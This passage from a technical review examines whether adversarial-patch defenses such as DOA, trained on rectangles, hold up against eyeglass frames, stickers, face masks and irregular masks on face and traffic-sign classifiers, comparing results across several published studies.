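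Training on squares does nothing to keep the bound tight for lines. If the bound were as tight for lines as for squares, the network would be about 20 points less accurate against the 16-pixel line on MNIST than against squares. If it were much looser, the network might withstand lines almost as well as squares. Attacking the network through line-shaped masks could help decide between these possibilities, but Chiang and colleagues report only certified accuracy for the other shapes. The high scores are easier to interpret, because any image certified against a diamond is safe from diamonds, however loose the bound.

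Nakagawa and colleagues' tests on one small MNIST network show how much the choice of bound can change the certified result for the same network. They divided the image into groups of four pixels and let the attacker make a limited change to one group. They tried three ways of simplifying the calculation, all valid for this attack. Two of them certified 70% of 100 test images, and the third certified 91%. An older method related to IBP certified only 2%, although part of that gap arises because it allows changes across the whole image.

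### Bounds for irregular outlines

Chiang and colleagues also certified networks against an attacker who may change any k pixels. Such a certificate covers every mask of k pixels, including thin, curved and scattered ones. The calculation changes only in the first layer, where each feature's interval widens by the sum of its k largest absolute weights.

For small k, certifying against any k pixels instead of only squares lowered certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer feature depends on every pixel, reached 90.8% certified accuracy against any four pixels, while the same type of network reached 91.5% against 2×2 squares. Certified accuracy against any ten pixels was still 86.8%. On CIFAR-10, it was 31.2% against any four pixels, compared with 35.5% against 2×2 squares.

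These networks were trained to resist the scattered attack, so their results don't show whether protection transfers from squares. They do show that a network can have strong guarantees that don't depend on the mask's shape, at least when the mask is tiny. Ten pixels cover 1.3% of an MNIST image, whereas the original eyeglass frame covers about 6.5% of a face image.

The method works less well for convolutional networks. One with 3×3 filters in its first layer reached only 75.9% against any four MNIST pixels. The bound is calculated separately for each window, as if all four changed pixels fell on that window's largest weights. This applies even to windows at opposite corners of the image, although the same four pixels can't be in both. Larger first-layer filters made the bound tighter, but the fully connected network still did better.

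More recent methods are only partly designed for irregular masks. Nakagawa and colleagues use square groups of pixels in a fixed grid, which they acknowledge may not capture the geometry of real patches. They tested only fully connected networks on small images.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, using graffiti and a sunbeam on traffic signs as examples. They describe the attack by a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, so the free pixels can form any outline. They then look for a set of ways to fill these pixels that provably leave the label correct, and estimate what share of all possible fillings this set contains. This is useful for accidental damage, where the colors are more or less random. It is a weaker guarantee against an adversary, because even if 99% of fillings are safe,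 an attacker who knows the network can still search the remaining 1%.

### Defenses that hide the patch

Another group of certified defenses hides parts of the image, or of the network's features, to prove that the prediction stays correct, rather than following intervals through the network. These defenses don't train on adversarial patches, so their results can't show whether DOA transfers. But they show how much shape matters to a defense based on where the patch could be.

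PatchGuard uses features with small receptive fields and hides the window of features with the most evidence for a label. Xiang and colleagues set the window's height and width separately for each rectangle they tested, so the defender knows the shape in advance. A defender facing an unfamiliar pair of glasses would not. The tests still involve a little transfer between shapes, because the final stage of training hides a 6×6 square of features, while a 16×144 patch requires a 4×20 window at test time. Xiang and colleagues call this final stage "provable adversarial training," although it hides features and puts no attack into the image.

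Turning a rectangle by 90 degrees changed its score, so the rectangle figures here are averages of the two orientations. Among the three shapes with exactly 2,304 pixels, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 14.2% for the square, 13.8% for the 72×32 rectangle and 12.7% for the 144×16 rectangle. On ImageNette, the same shapes scored 79.4%, 79.3% and 79.2%. Rectangles with 2,112 pixels scored slightly higher, at 14.8% on ImageNet and 80.3% on ImageNette. At equal area, thinness therefore lowered accuracy slightly on ImageNet and hardly at all on ImageNette. The thinnest patch was still 16 pixels wide, about as wide as the network's receptive fields, so this is a milder test than a one-pixel line.

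*PatchCleanser* works with any classifier. It lays a blank rectangle over the image at a fixed set of positions, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch. If the network gives different labels at different positions, the defense takes each image whose label disagrees with the majority and tries a second blank rectangle at every position. If one of these images keeps its label wherever the second rectangle is placed, the defense returns that label.

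The guarantee depends on whether the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of blank rectangles. If it does, hiding the patch always restores the correct label. A wrong label then can't survive the second round, because one of the second rectangles will hide the patch.

This defense can handle an attacker who chooses the shape. In the test, the attacker could use any rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224×224 image, from a 22×22 square to a strip one pixel high that spans the picture. Six rectangles are enough to cover all of these, and the defense uses blank rectangles based on all six. The table compares the resulting certified accuracy on 500 images per dataset with that for a single square of known size. It also compares two separate squares with one square of the same total area.

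| Attack | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of pixels | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% of pixels | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

The drop of 18.4 points on ImageNet for arbitrary rectangles reflects all the rectangles together, not the harm done by any one thin shape, because a certified image has to withstand every rectangle at every position. The rectangles used to cover the patches are also larger than the patches. The longest, at 5×224, has 1,120 pixels, more than twice as many as the attacker may change. With two patches, the defense has to cover both at once, so the check requires correct answers under as many as four blank rectangles. In both cases, much of the loss occurs because the defense doesn't know the attack's geometry.

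### The cost of covering a pair of glasses

A defender who wants to certify a face recognizer against eyeglass frames could treat the frame as a solid rectangle. For the 176×64 frame described earlier, that rectangle covers 22% of a 224×224 image, although the frame itself covers only about 6.5%.

The blank rectangles have to be even larger. To cover a patch p pixels long on an axis of n pixels, *PatchCleanser* places k blank rectangles s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and makes each one p + s − 1 pixels long. By default, k is 6 on each axis. For the frame's rectangle, that gives blank rectangles of 184×90 pixels, each covering 33% of the image. The network would have to recognize a face with any two of them in place, which together can hide 66% of the image.

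Results for square patches on ImageNet give a rough idea of the loss in certified accuracy. It was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% for a 64×64 patch (8%) and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch (25%). The frame's own area falls between the first two patch sizes, but the rectangle around it is close in area to the third. The estimate is only rough because faces are not ImageNet photographs and the frame's rectangle is not square.

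A defender could blank out only the pixels under the frame instead of a rectangle, but would then need a separate mask for each possible position. The 176×64 frame has 7,889 positions in the image, which makes about 31 million pairs to check. Face photographs are often cropped so that the eyes land in nearly the same place, which would greatly reduce the number. But the guarantee would then apply only to glasses with that outline, worn where the defender expects them.

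A newer masking defense would hide even more of a face if it used solid masks to cover glasses. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed *MRCert* to certify images that might already contain a patch when they reach the classifier. Earlier masking methods can't do this because they require the predictions on masked images to match the prediction on the unmasked image, which the patch has already made wrong. *MRCert*'s certificate requires consistent predictions under three masks for an unaltered image and four for a patched one. Zhou and colleagues assume a single square patch and certify 35.1% of patched ImageNet images when that square is 16 pixels wide. Three of the 184×90 rectangles needed for the glasses could hide more than 80% of a face image.

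## The first experiments on eyeglasses, stop-sign stickers and drawn shapes

Chiang and colleagues compared shapes of equal area, but on tiny images and with proofs instead of attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked DOA networks with the eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers that the method was meant to resist. They published most of their results in September 2019 and added a test with drawn shapes, including a heart, in a February 2020 revision. The networks are small by today's standards. The face network has 16 layers and distinguishes ten people, and the traffic-sign network has four layers and distinguishes 16 kinds of sign.

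### Eyeglass frames

The face experiments use 3,178 photographs of ten celebrities for training and 470 for testing. Wu and colleagues started from VGGFace, a network trained to recognize 2,622 people. They kept its convolutional layers and replaced the final layers with smaller ones for the ten celebrities. The resulting network correctly identified about 99% of the test faces.

The white-box dodging attack starts from the most harmful of five frame colors and takes up to 300 gradient steps. The frames cover 6.5% of the image, about two thirds of the area covered by the training rectangles.

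For comparison, Wu and colleagues tested two defenses against faint, image-wide noise. One was ordinary adversarial training, with a limit of 4 or 8 on the change to each pixel value. Training failed to make progress at a limit of 16, so they also tried a curriculum that started at a limit of 4 and doubled it in stages to 32. The other defense was randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image (here 1,000), each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

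Neither defense worked well against the frames. Under strong attacks, robust accuracy was below 40% with adversarial training and below 20% with smoothing. Smoothing did much better against the noise it was designed for. At the largest noise level tested, a smoothed network still classified 82.98% of the faces correctly, compared with 3.19% for an undefended one.

DOA networks were far more robust to the frames than either alternative. Wu and colleagues show these results as graphs, but Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, give numbers for the same attack on the same ten people. They trained DOA with 70×70 squares and compared it with their own training method, GDPA. The table shows the percentage of test faces classified correctly.

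| Training method | No attack | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on image-wide noise | 97.3 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 36.6 |
| DOA, gradient-guided search | 99.2 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| GDPA | 99.6 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

The improvement from DOA is much too large to be sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for 470 images. Tong and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DOA, also reported an 80% improvement, but found that DOA fails against adversarial face masks. Accuracy was still falling between 200 and 300 steps, so a longer attack might lower the DOA figures further.

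The frames are also a demanding test for their size. Li and Ji attacked an undefended face network with squares, using the ROA's exhaustive search and 50 optimization steps. The attack succeeded on 86.0% of images when the squares covered 5% of the image and on 99.6% when they covered 10%. The frames cover 6.5%, and after 100 steps the undefended network got almost every image wrong. The attacks used different numbers of steps, but the frames clearly aren't harmless just because they are thin.

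DOA with exhaustive search still lost 13.1 points of accuracy to the frames. Measuring how much of this loss comes from the change of shape would require the same network's accuracy against an equally strong attack confined to the square used in training. The results for GDPA give an indirect answer. GDPA uses a second network, called a generator, to choose the patch's position and content together. During training, the generator learns to fool the classifier while the classifier learns to resist.

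The GDPA patches were also 70×70 squares, yet this network lost only 4.7 points to the frames. Most of DOA's loss could therefore have been avoided while still training on squares. GDPA may have produced better training attacks by choosing position and content together. Longer training could also explain the difference, because GDPA training on faces ran for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with five for DOA in the original experiments.

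Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained on 100×50 and 70×70 rectangles were about equally robust to the frames, as long as training used enough PGD steps inside the rectangle. This is weak evidence on whether the training shape matters, because the two rectangles have similar compactness (0.70 and 0.79), while simplified glasses have a compactness of 0.15 or less. Training on a strip as thin as the rim of the frames would have been a stronger test.

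### Stop-sign stickers

Wu and colleagues trained the traffic-sign networks on 3,509 images and attacked 40 stop signs. The attack fills a fixed set of small rectangles with random noise and then optimizes their colors for up to 1,000 steps. The first column of figures in the following table gives accuracy on unaltered signs of all 16 kinds, and the others give robust accuracy on the stop signs. All the DOA networks used 30 PGD steps in training.

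| Defense | All signs, no attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 96.95% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| DOA, 7×7, exhaustive search | 92.51% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| DOA, 7×7, gradient-guided search | 95.82% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
| DOA, 10×5, exhaustive search | 95.59% | 86.5% | 84% | 82.5% |

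The most robust network also made the most mistakes on unaltered signs. It recognized every unaltered stop sign, but its accuracy on all signs was about six percentage points lower than the undefended network's.

In this table, the square seems to be a better training shape than the longer rectangle. But Wu and colleagues trained 16 DOA networks, varying the rectangle, the search method and the number of PGD steps. The next table gives the robust accuracy of all 16 after 1,000 attack steps.

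| PGD steps in training | 10×5, exhaustive | 7×7, exhaustive | 10×5, gradient-guided | 7×7, gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 85% | 78% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 85% | 79% | 80.5% | 83% |
| 30 | 82.5% | 90.5% | 81% | 84% |
| 50 | 73.5% | 88.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

With exhaustive search and 20 PGD steps, the longer rectangle did better than the square, at 85% against 79%. The square did better with the other three settings. On average, it led by 7.75 points with exhaustive search and 1.75 points with gradient-guided search.

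These differences are hard to distinguish from chance. Each of the 40 stop signs accounts for 2.5 points, so the eight-point difference at 30 steps amounts to about three signs. A result of 36 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The reported figures differ by multiples of 0.5 points, so they are presumably averages over several attacks, but repeating an attack on the same signs doesn't enlarge the sample of signs.

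Changing only the number and size of PGD steps moved accuracy by up to 14 points for the longer rectangle and 11.5 for the square, with no steady trend. Wu and colleagues made the steps smaller as they increased their number, from 7 steps of size 32 to 50 steps of size 4, so the results can't show the effect of more steps alone.

The 90.5% is the highest of the 16 results, which average 81.5%, so it probably overstates DOA's performance a little. But even the worst DOA network, at 71%, did better than the best version of randomized smoothing, so protection against these stickers doesn't depend on finding the right training rectangle.

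Li and Ji obtained almost the same results on signs. After 1,000 steps, the undefended network scored 24.3%, DOA with gradient-guided search 82.8% and DOA with exhaustive search 90.8%, all within 1.2 points of the original figures. This agreement is surprisingly close, given how much the original results vary with training settings. Shared code may partly explain it, since Wu and colleagues have released theirs. Li and Ji's GDPA network, trained on 7×7 squares, reached 94.6%.

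The sticker results suggest that a network trained on one rectangle at a time can withstand several at once, at least at the positions tested.

### Triangles, a circle and a heart

An appendix to the revised paper contains the most direct test of irregular outlines. Wu and colleagues drew three new masks: a group of triangles with a circle, a single large triangle, and a heart covering 8% of the face. They used these masks to attack both the face and the traffic-sign networks. They conclude that DOA generalizes well to these patterns on both tasks.

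The test adds curved and slanted edges, which the stop-sign stickers lack. Wu and colleagues published the method and the sizes of the training rectangles before this test, so they probably did not choose those sizes to suit the new masks.

But the two single shapes are compact, unlike eyeglass frames. An equilateral triangle has a compactness of 0.60, not far below the 0.70 of the 100×50 training rectangle. A heart made of a square with a half-disc on each of two neighboring sides has a compactness of 0.85, which is higher than a square's.

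The heart also nearly fits inside a training rectangle. If it covers 8% of a 224×224 image, the idealized heart is about 81 pixels wide and 74 high, and about 94% of it fits inside a 70×70 square. The containment proof doesn't apply to the remaining 6%, and DOA doesn't meet the proof's conditions anyway. Still, a network that has learned to resist a 70×70 square has already been trained against attacks on almost the same pixels. Success against the heart is good evidence that a curved edge does little harm by itself, but weaker evidence about masks that spread across the face.

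The group of triangles and a circle is less compact, because it has several pieces. The results on this group and on the stop-sign stickers suggest that dividing a mask into pieces doesn't defeat DOA. Measuring the effect of division would require comparing the group with a single piece of the same total area in the same part of the face.

Wu and colleagues have also released a face network trained on circles. According to their release page, each circle is the largest that fits in an 80×80 square. It covers about 5,030 pixels, or 10% of the image, compared with 4,900 pixels for the 70×70 square. The two networks were trained with the same search method, number of PGD steps and step size, so attacking both with squares, discs and glasses would be a well-controlled test of the effect of training shape. The release page gives no accuracy figures for the circle network.

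### Squares larger than the training rectangle

In a third set of attacks, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of a mask's size while keeping its shape fixed. They used a square version of Brown and colleagues' round universal patch, placed it at random positions and angles, and varied its area from 5% to 25% of the image.

For faces, they optimized each patch on 27 images, three for each of nine people, to make the network classify them as a tenth person. They then measured accuracy on other photographs of the nine. The DOA networks in the table were trained with 50 PGD steps and rectangles covering about 10% of the image.

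| Patch area | Side (pixels) | Undefended | 100×50, exhaustive | 100×50, gradient-guided | 70×70, exhaustive | 70×70, gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.30% | 99.30% | 99.53% | 99.41% | 98.83% |
| 5% | 50 | 80.69% | 98.70% | 98.41% | 98.37% | 97.51% |
| 10% | 71 | 41.21% | 97.83% | 96.75% | 97.29% | 96.31% |
| 15% | 87 | 19.41% | 97.18% | 87.42% | 96.53% | 93.82% |
| 20% | 100 | 9.76% | 81.24% | 57.48% | 63.23% | 92.19% |
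| 25% | 112 | 5.75% | 24.19% | 24.62% | 44.14% | 31.34% |

Protection extends somewhat beyond the area used in training, which was 10% of the image. When the attack covered 15%, both networks trained with exhaustive search still classified more than 96% of the faces correctly. At 25%, all four networks were below 45%. The area at which accuracy drops sharply differs greatly between networks. At 20%, the two 70×70 networks scored 63.23% and 92.19%, although they differed only in how training searched for the rectangle's position.

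Compactness can't explain the collapse, because it is the same in every row. Position could explain part of it, since a larger patch is more likely to cover the middle of the image. If every position inside the image is equally likely and the patch is not rotated, the chance of covering the center is about 8% for the smallest patch, 40% for the 87-pixel patch, 65% for the 100-pixel patch and 100% for the 112-pixel patch. But the best networks made mistakes on only about 3% of images with the 87-pixel patch, far fewer than the 40% whose center it would cover, so covering the center is not enough to fool them.

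Area and boundary length both grow with the square, so these results alone can't separate their effects. The eyeglass results help because the simplified glasses described earlier have longer boundaries (520 and about 1,000 pixels) than a 112×112 square (448 pixels). If a long boundary or low compactness determined how hard a shape is to resist, the glasses should have been harder to resist than the large square.

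The opposite happened. Li and Ji's DOA networks kept more than 80% accuracy against the glasses, while Wu and colleagues' networks kept less than 45% against the large square. The difference between the attacks strengthens the comparison, because the glasses attack optimizes its colors for each image, whereas one universal patch has to work on all of them.

Both the area of the mask and the number of windows it touches predict the right order. The glasses cover 6.5% of the image and the large square covers 25%. With windows 41 pixels wide, the narrow glasses touch about 12,300 windows, the wide glasses about 21,600 and the large square about 23,100. Separating the effect of area from that of extent would require a large, thin mask, such as a frame around the whole face, with the same area as a compact one.

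On traffic signs, accuracy fell gradually as patches grew beyond the size of the training rectangles, which covered about 5% of the image. With patches covering 10% of the image, a DOA network trained on 7×7 squares with gradient-guided search and 30 PGD steps classified 88.41% of the signs correctly, compared with 58.62% for the undefended network. The figures were 81.79% and 40.68% at 15% patch area, 72.30% and 33.10% at 20%, and 58.71% and 22.47% at 25%. The DOA network thus still classified most signs correctly at five times the training area, whereas the face networks had collapsed at two and a half times. The multiple of the training area up to which DOA works is therefore not fixed.

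Matching the training shape to the square test patch did not reliably help either. Among sign networks trained with exhaustive search and 50 PGD steps, the one trained on 10×5 rectangles had 90.42% accuracy against a patch covering 10% of the image, and the one trained on 7×7 squares had 75.96%. Without a patch, their accuracies were 96.42% and 87.08%, so part of the gap existed before the attack. With the same training settings, the square-trained network did better against the stop-sign stickers, with 88.5% accuracy compared with 73.5% for the rectangle-trained one.

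A mismatch in the kind of attack mattered more, and it made the network less robust to small patches than having no defense. Against a patch covering 5% of a face image, the undefended network scored 80.69%, while one trained on faint noise with curriculum training scored only 48.26%. With patches covering 15% or more, the noise-trained network did better than the undefended one, but it remained far behind DOA until the patch covered 25% of the image.

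### Masks with fixed positions

In these experiments, the attacker can't move the digital glasses or stickers. This is realistic for glasses but less so for stickers, which an attacker can put anywhere on a sign. Eykholt and colleagues chose the sticker positions before DOA existed, and an attacker who knew about DOA could search for the positions where the DOA network is weakest.

Li and Ji measured how much choosing the position improves an attack, though only on undefended networks. On faces, squares covering 2% of the image succeeded 58.8% of the time at random positions and 76.4% at positions chosen by the generator. With squares covering 10%, random positions already succeeded 96.5% of the time, and chosen positions raised this only to 99.5%. Choosing the position could help more against a DOA network, because badly placed attacks usually fail there, or less, because DOA training already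 includes a search for damaging positions.

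## Independent tests on face recognition

Wu and colleagues, and later Li and Ji, tested DOA on only one face network, VGGFace, and ten people. Other researchers have since applied DOA to newer face networks and to other accessories, such as face masks. Their results are much less favorable, but it is often unclear whether the change of shape is the cause.

### Five networks and three accessories

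Tong and colleagues used DOA as the test case for *FACESEC*. Two of them had also developed DOA, so this is a follow-up test, not an independent one.

Tong and colleagues attacked five publicly available networks already trained on large collections of faces: VGGFace, FaceNet, and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. They added a final layer that chooses among 100 people and trained each network on 150 photographs per person. They tested on one other photograph of each person, so each percentage point in the results represents one photograph.

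The three accessories differ in much more than shape. The table gives figures for the frames on the assumption that they are the original size, and gives the face mask's area before the software fits it to the face.

| Accessory | Area share | Pieces | Position | Colors the attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | about 6.5% | 1 | around the eyes | about 3,260, one per pixel |
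| Stickers | about 20% | 3 | cheeks and forehead | about 10,000, one per pixel |
| Face mask | about 25% | 1 | lower face | 128, one per grid cell |

Each attack ran for 200 steps and could give the masked pixels any valid value. Before DOA, white-box dodging attacks with each accessory fooled every network on at least 94% of the photographs.

### How the face-mask attack works

Cloth is too coarse to hold a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel, so Tong and colleagues let the attacker choose only the colors of a grid 16 cells wide and 8 high. They turn this grid into a face mask as follows.

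1. Enlarge the grid to 160×80 pixels, so that each cell becomes a block of 10×10 pixels, and place it on a black 224×224 background.
2. Cut the grid down the middle into a left and a right half, each with four corners.
3. Choose where each corner should lie on the face, and stretch each half to fit.
4. Add the result to the photograph and clip any pixel value that falls outside the valid range.

The stretching in step 3 is a perspective transformation, the same operation that makes a flat poster look right when it hangs on a wall seen from the side. For each pixel (x, y) of the finished face mask, it finds the point (u, v) of the flat grid that supplies the color:

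u = (n₁₁x + n₁₂y + n₁₃) / (n₃₁x + n₃₂y + n₃₃)

v = (n₂₁x + n₂₂y + n₂₃) / (n₃₁x + n₃₂y + n₃₃)

The four corners of each half determine its nine coefficients, up to a common factor that cancels out.

The attack then looks for the grid c that solves

maximize over c: L( f(x + M·T(c); θ), y )

where T stands for steps 1 to 3. The attacker can compute how the loss depends on each of the 128 colors, because T passes the gradient back from the pixels to the cells. A cell's gradient combines those of the roughly 100 pixels it controls, so changing its color helps only if the change raises the loss over the whole block. Each attack step adds the new gradient to a decaying total of the earlier ones and moves every color by a fixed amount in the direction of the total's sign.

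The formula, as written, adds the grid's colors to the photograph's colors instead of replacing them. The nose and mouth could therefore partly show through, whereas a real face mask would hide them.

### Opposite results on VGGFace and FaceNet

Tong and colleagues retrained all five networks with DOA and repeated the attacks. Face masks still succeeded on more than 70% of the photographs against VGGFace and the three ArcFace networks. Against FaceNet, their success rate fell from 100% to 24%.

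With either of the other two accessories, frames or stickers, VGGFace classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly, but DOA was considerably less effective at protecting FaceNet.

Sampling error can't explain a difference this large. With 100 test photographs, a measured success rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 33%. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. In the original experiments, small changes to the training procedure shifted accuracy against large squares by as much as 35 points. Training each network several times would show how much of the gap between FaceNet and the others comes from its architecture.

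### Can area explain it?

On VGGFace, area alone would predict that the face mask succeeds and the stickers fail. The original DOA networks, also based on VGGFace, misclassified more than half of the faces when a universal square patch covered 25% of the image. The face-mask attack instead chooses new colors for each photograph, so its success rate of more than 70% is about what a square of the same area might achieve.

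The stickers cover almost as much of the image, but Wu and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse as a square grows from 20% to 25% of the image. The stickers are also in three pieces. If the pieces are equal in size, each covers less than 7% of the image, less than the rectangles in the original training. Tong and colleagues don't give the size of the rectangle they used.

The face mask's outline gives little reason to expect training on rectangles to fail against it. Before fitting, the mask is twice as wide as it is high, like the 100×50 training rectangle, and has the same compactness of 0.70. It touches 24,000 of the 41-pixel-wide windows, close to the 23,100 that the 112-pixel square touches. On VGGFace, then, the face mask behaves much like an oversized training rectangle.

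The FaceNet results contradict this explanation. DOA handled the face mask best, although it was the largest accessory, and attacks with the frames succeeded more often, although the frames have about a quarter of its area. Compactness fits the FaceNet results, since the face mask is the most compact of the three, but it doesn't fit the VGGFace results. No measure calculated from the mask alone can fit both, because the three masks are identical for both networks but the results rank them differently. A successful prediction has to include something about the network or its training.

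### Where the rectangles land

The location of the training rectangles could provide that link, because the most damaging place for a rectangle depends on the network. If VGGFace relies mainly on the eyes, most of its training rectangles will land there and it will learn to resist attacks with glasses. If FaceNet relies more on the nose and mouth, more of its rectangles will land in the area a face mask covers. The same training procedure would then produce opposite results for the two networks.

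This explanation would be easy to test, since the training software already computes the position of every rectangle. Researchers could count how often the rectangles covered each part of the face for each network, then check whether the most-covered parts match the accessories that network withstands. Without that check, the explanation is only plausible. It also has to account for FaceNet's weakness against stickers, two of which sit on the cheeks, close to or partly within the area the face mask covers.

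The success of an attack on an undefended network can depend more on the pattern's location than on its area. Tong and colleagues also optimized universal patterns, each of which had to work on a batch of photographs. At every step, the attack raised the loss on the photograph for which the network was hardest to fool. The table gives the success rates when ten photographs shared a pattern, with the DOA results for comparison.

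| Network | Frames, shared pattern | Stickers, shared pattern | Face mask, shared pattern | Face mask after DOA, separate patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 52% | 34% | 88% | more than 70% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 98% | 100% | 24% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 44% | 9% | 90% | more than 70% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 38% | 6% | 81% | more than 70% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 19% | 3% | 90% | more than 70% |

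The stickers cover about three times the area of the frames but did less damage to all five networks. This supports Tong and colleagues' view that the cheeks and forehead matter less for recognition. Shape may also contribute, since the frames are thinner, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

The white-box tests do not separate strong attacks from weak ones, because every attack succeeds almost every time. Sharing a pattern makes the task harder, and at these rates the face mask succeeds much more often than the other two attacks on every network except FaceNet, where all three remain near 100%. The face mask was probably the strongest attack before DOA, so its success afterwards does not necessarily mean that DOA transfers especially badly to its shape.

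The face-mask results for the 18-layer and 101-layer ArcFace networks are identical at all four batch sizes tested, which may be a copying error. The face mask also has an advantage with VGGFace and the 50-layer ArcFace network, so the finding doesn't depend on those two sets of results.

Impersonation attacks also suggest that the network matters, because the most successful accessory differed between two ArcFace networks even before DOA's training on rectangles. Against the 18-layer network, stickers succeeded 94% of the time, frames 89% and face masks 77%. The order was reversed against the 101-layer network, with face masks at 73%, frames at 58% and stickers at 50%.

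### Fine noise and coarse blocks

Tong and colleagues also emphasize that frames and stickers, like the training rectangles, vary in color from pixel to pixel, while the face mask consists of uniform blocks. A network might learn to ignore fine noise without learning to ignore large blocks of color.

Every color grid is also a possible pixel-by-pixel filling of the same mask, so the best pixel-by-pixel pattern must do at least as much harm as the best grid. The grid could succeed against DOA only because training left the network unprepared for blocks of color.

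VGGFace and the ArcFace networks fit this account, but FaceNet again does not, since it withstood the blocks better than the fine noise. *FACESEC* changes area, location, outline and color resolution together. To isolate the effect of color resolution, researchers could attack the same network with a face mask colored pixel by pixel, or print coarse blocks on the stickers.

FaceNet's low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. DOA could have made harmful grids of 128 colors harder to find by climbing the loss, without removing them. One way to check is to make face masks for other networks and try them on the retrained FaceNet. Before DOA, such masks fooled FaceNet 30% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to its architecture or training photographs. If they still fooled it 30% of the time after DOA, the white-box figure of 24% would be too low.

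### A network that fails against rectangles too

*FACESEC* doesn't include an attack with the rectangle used in training, so it can't show how much protection DOA loses when the shape changes. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer because it tests DOA against both worn accessories and random rectangles. The paper presents a different defense and includes DOA as one of several alternatives.

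Their network is MobileFaceNet, a small network for phones, trained to recognize 100 people from 112×112 photographs. Besides glasses, stickers and a respirator-style face mask, they tested two kinds of random mask, one of which consists of rectangles. The rectangular masks can apparently have several parts, because one of the other defenses required the number of parts.

The others are F-masks, which have irregular, rounded outlines. To make one, the software draws a random number for every spatial frequency, from broad gradients to fine detail, and shrinks the numbers for fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform turns all the numbers into a smooth grey image. The mask consists of the brightest pixels, and the share kept sets its area.

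The table gives robust accuracy against a white-box dodging attack of 100 PGD steps. The last column is from a separate test without DOA, in which Liu and colleagues hid exactly the attacked pixels before passing the image to an ordinarily trained network. The result indicates how much useful information each mask covers.

| Mask | Ordinary training | DOA | Ordinary training, attacked pixels hidden |
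|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.43% | 80.07% | – |
| Glasses | 0.00% | 3.15% | 64.23% |
| Stickers | 0.04% | 24.58% | 82.96% |
| Respirator | 0.00% | 1.20% | 61.95% |
| Random rectangles | 14.12% | 30.77% | 79.27% |
| F-masks | 5.51% | 12.47% | 55.32% |

DOA offers almost no protection against the glasses in this test, in sharp contrast to Li and Ji's results. The attack was not unusually strong, since Liu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 of the full range, while the original eyeglass attack had no such limit. Allowing larger changes could not improve DOA's worst-case performance.

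The score for random rectangles is the most informative. A network that had learned to resist rectangles but not other shapes should do well on this test. This network misclassified more than two thirds of the images with random rectangles, and it also lost nine percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The original DOA face networks had neither problem.

Weak training is therefore a likely cause of the failure on glasses. But the test rectangles might also have been much larger or more numerous than those used in training. Liu and colleagues report neither how much area their test masks covered nor the settings they used for DOA, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Testing the same network with one rectangle of the training size would show whether the training was weak.

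The random rectangles and F-masks also vary from image to image. Even the undefended network withstood 14.12% of the rectangle attacks, presumably because some rectangles were small or lay in harmless places. Comparing the average score on these shapes with the score on a fixed pair of glasses therefore makes the glasses look harder to defend against than they would if compared with rectangles of the same size.

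DOA improved accuracy by 24.5 points against stickers and 16.7 against random rectangles, but by only 7.0 against F-masks, 3.2 against glasses and 1.2 against the respirator. At first sight, this supports the idea that DOA works best on masks with straight sides and right angles. The stickers are also mostly rectangles if they have the same outlines as in *FACESEC*.

Where each mask sits on the face predicts nearly the same order. Hiding the pixels under the stickers lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 6.5 points, while hiding those under the glasses lowered it by 25.2 and those under the respirator by 27.5. The glasses and the respirator cover parts of the face that the network relies on, so even a defense that ignored everything inside the mask would lose more accuracy against them than against the stickers. F-masks are the exception, because they hide the most information,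 yet DOA did better against them than against glasses.

The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tried three other attack methods, with accuracy always lowest against the glasses and the respirator. The highest accuracy against glasses was 13.34%, compared with 51.13% against stickers, both with a method that randomly shifts, turns and resizes the image during optimization. They describe the three methods as stronger than plain PGD, but plain PGD lowered the DOA network's accuracy the most with every mask.

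Accuracy was higher under impersonation attacks, as one would expect when the attacker must make the network output a particular wrong name. The DOA network correctly classified 63.73% of the images with stickers, 50.15% with random rectangles, 29.21% with glasses, 22.59% with F-masks and 16.35% with the respirator.

### Glasses in a simulated 3D scene

The networks above are closed-set systems, which classify each face as one of the people in their training data. Many practical systems are open-set and have to compare photographs of people who were not in the training data. An open-set network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two photographs are accepted as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough.

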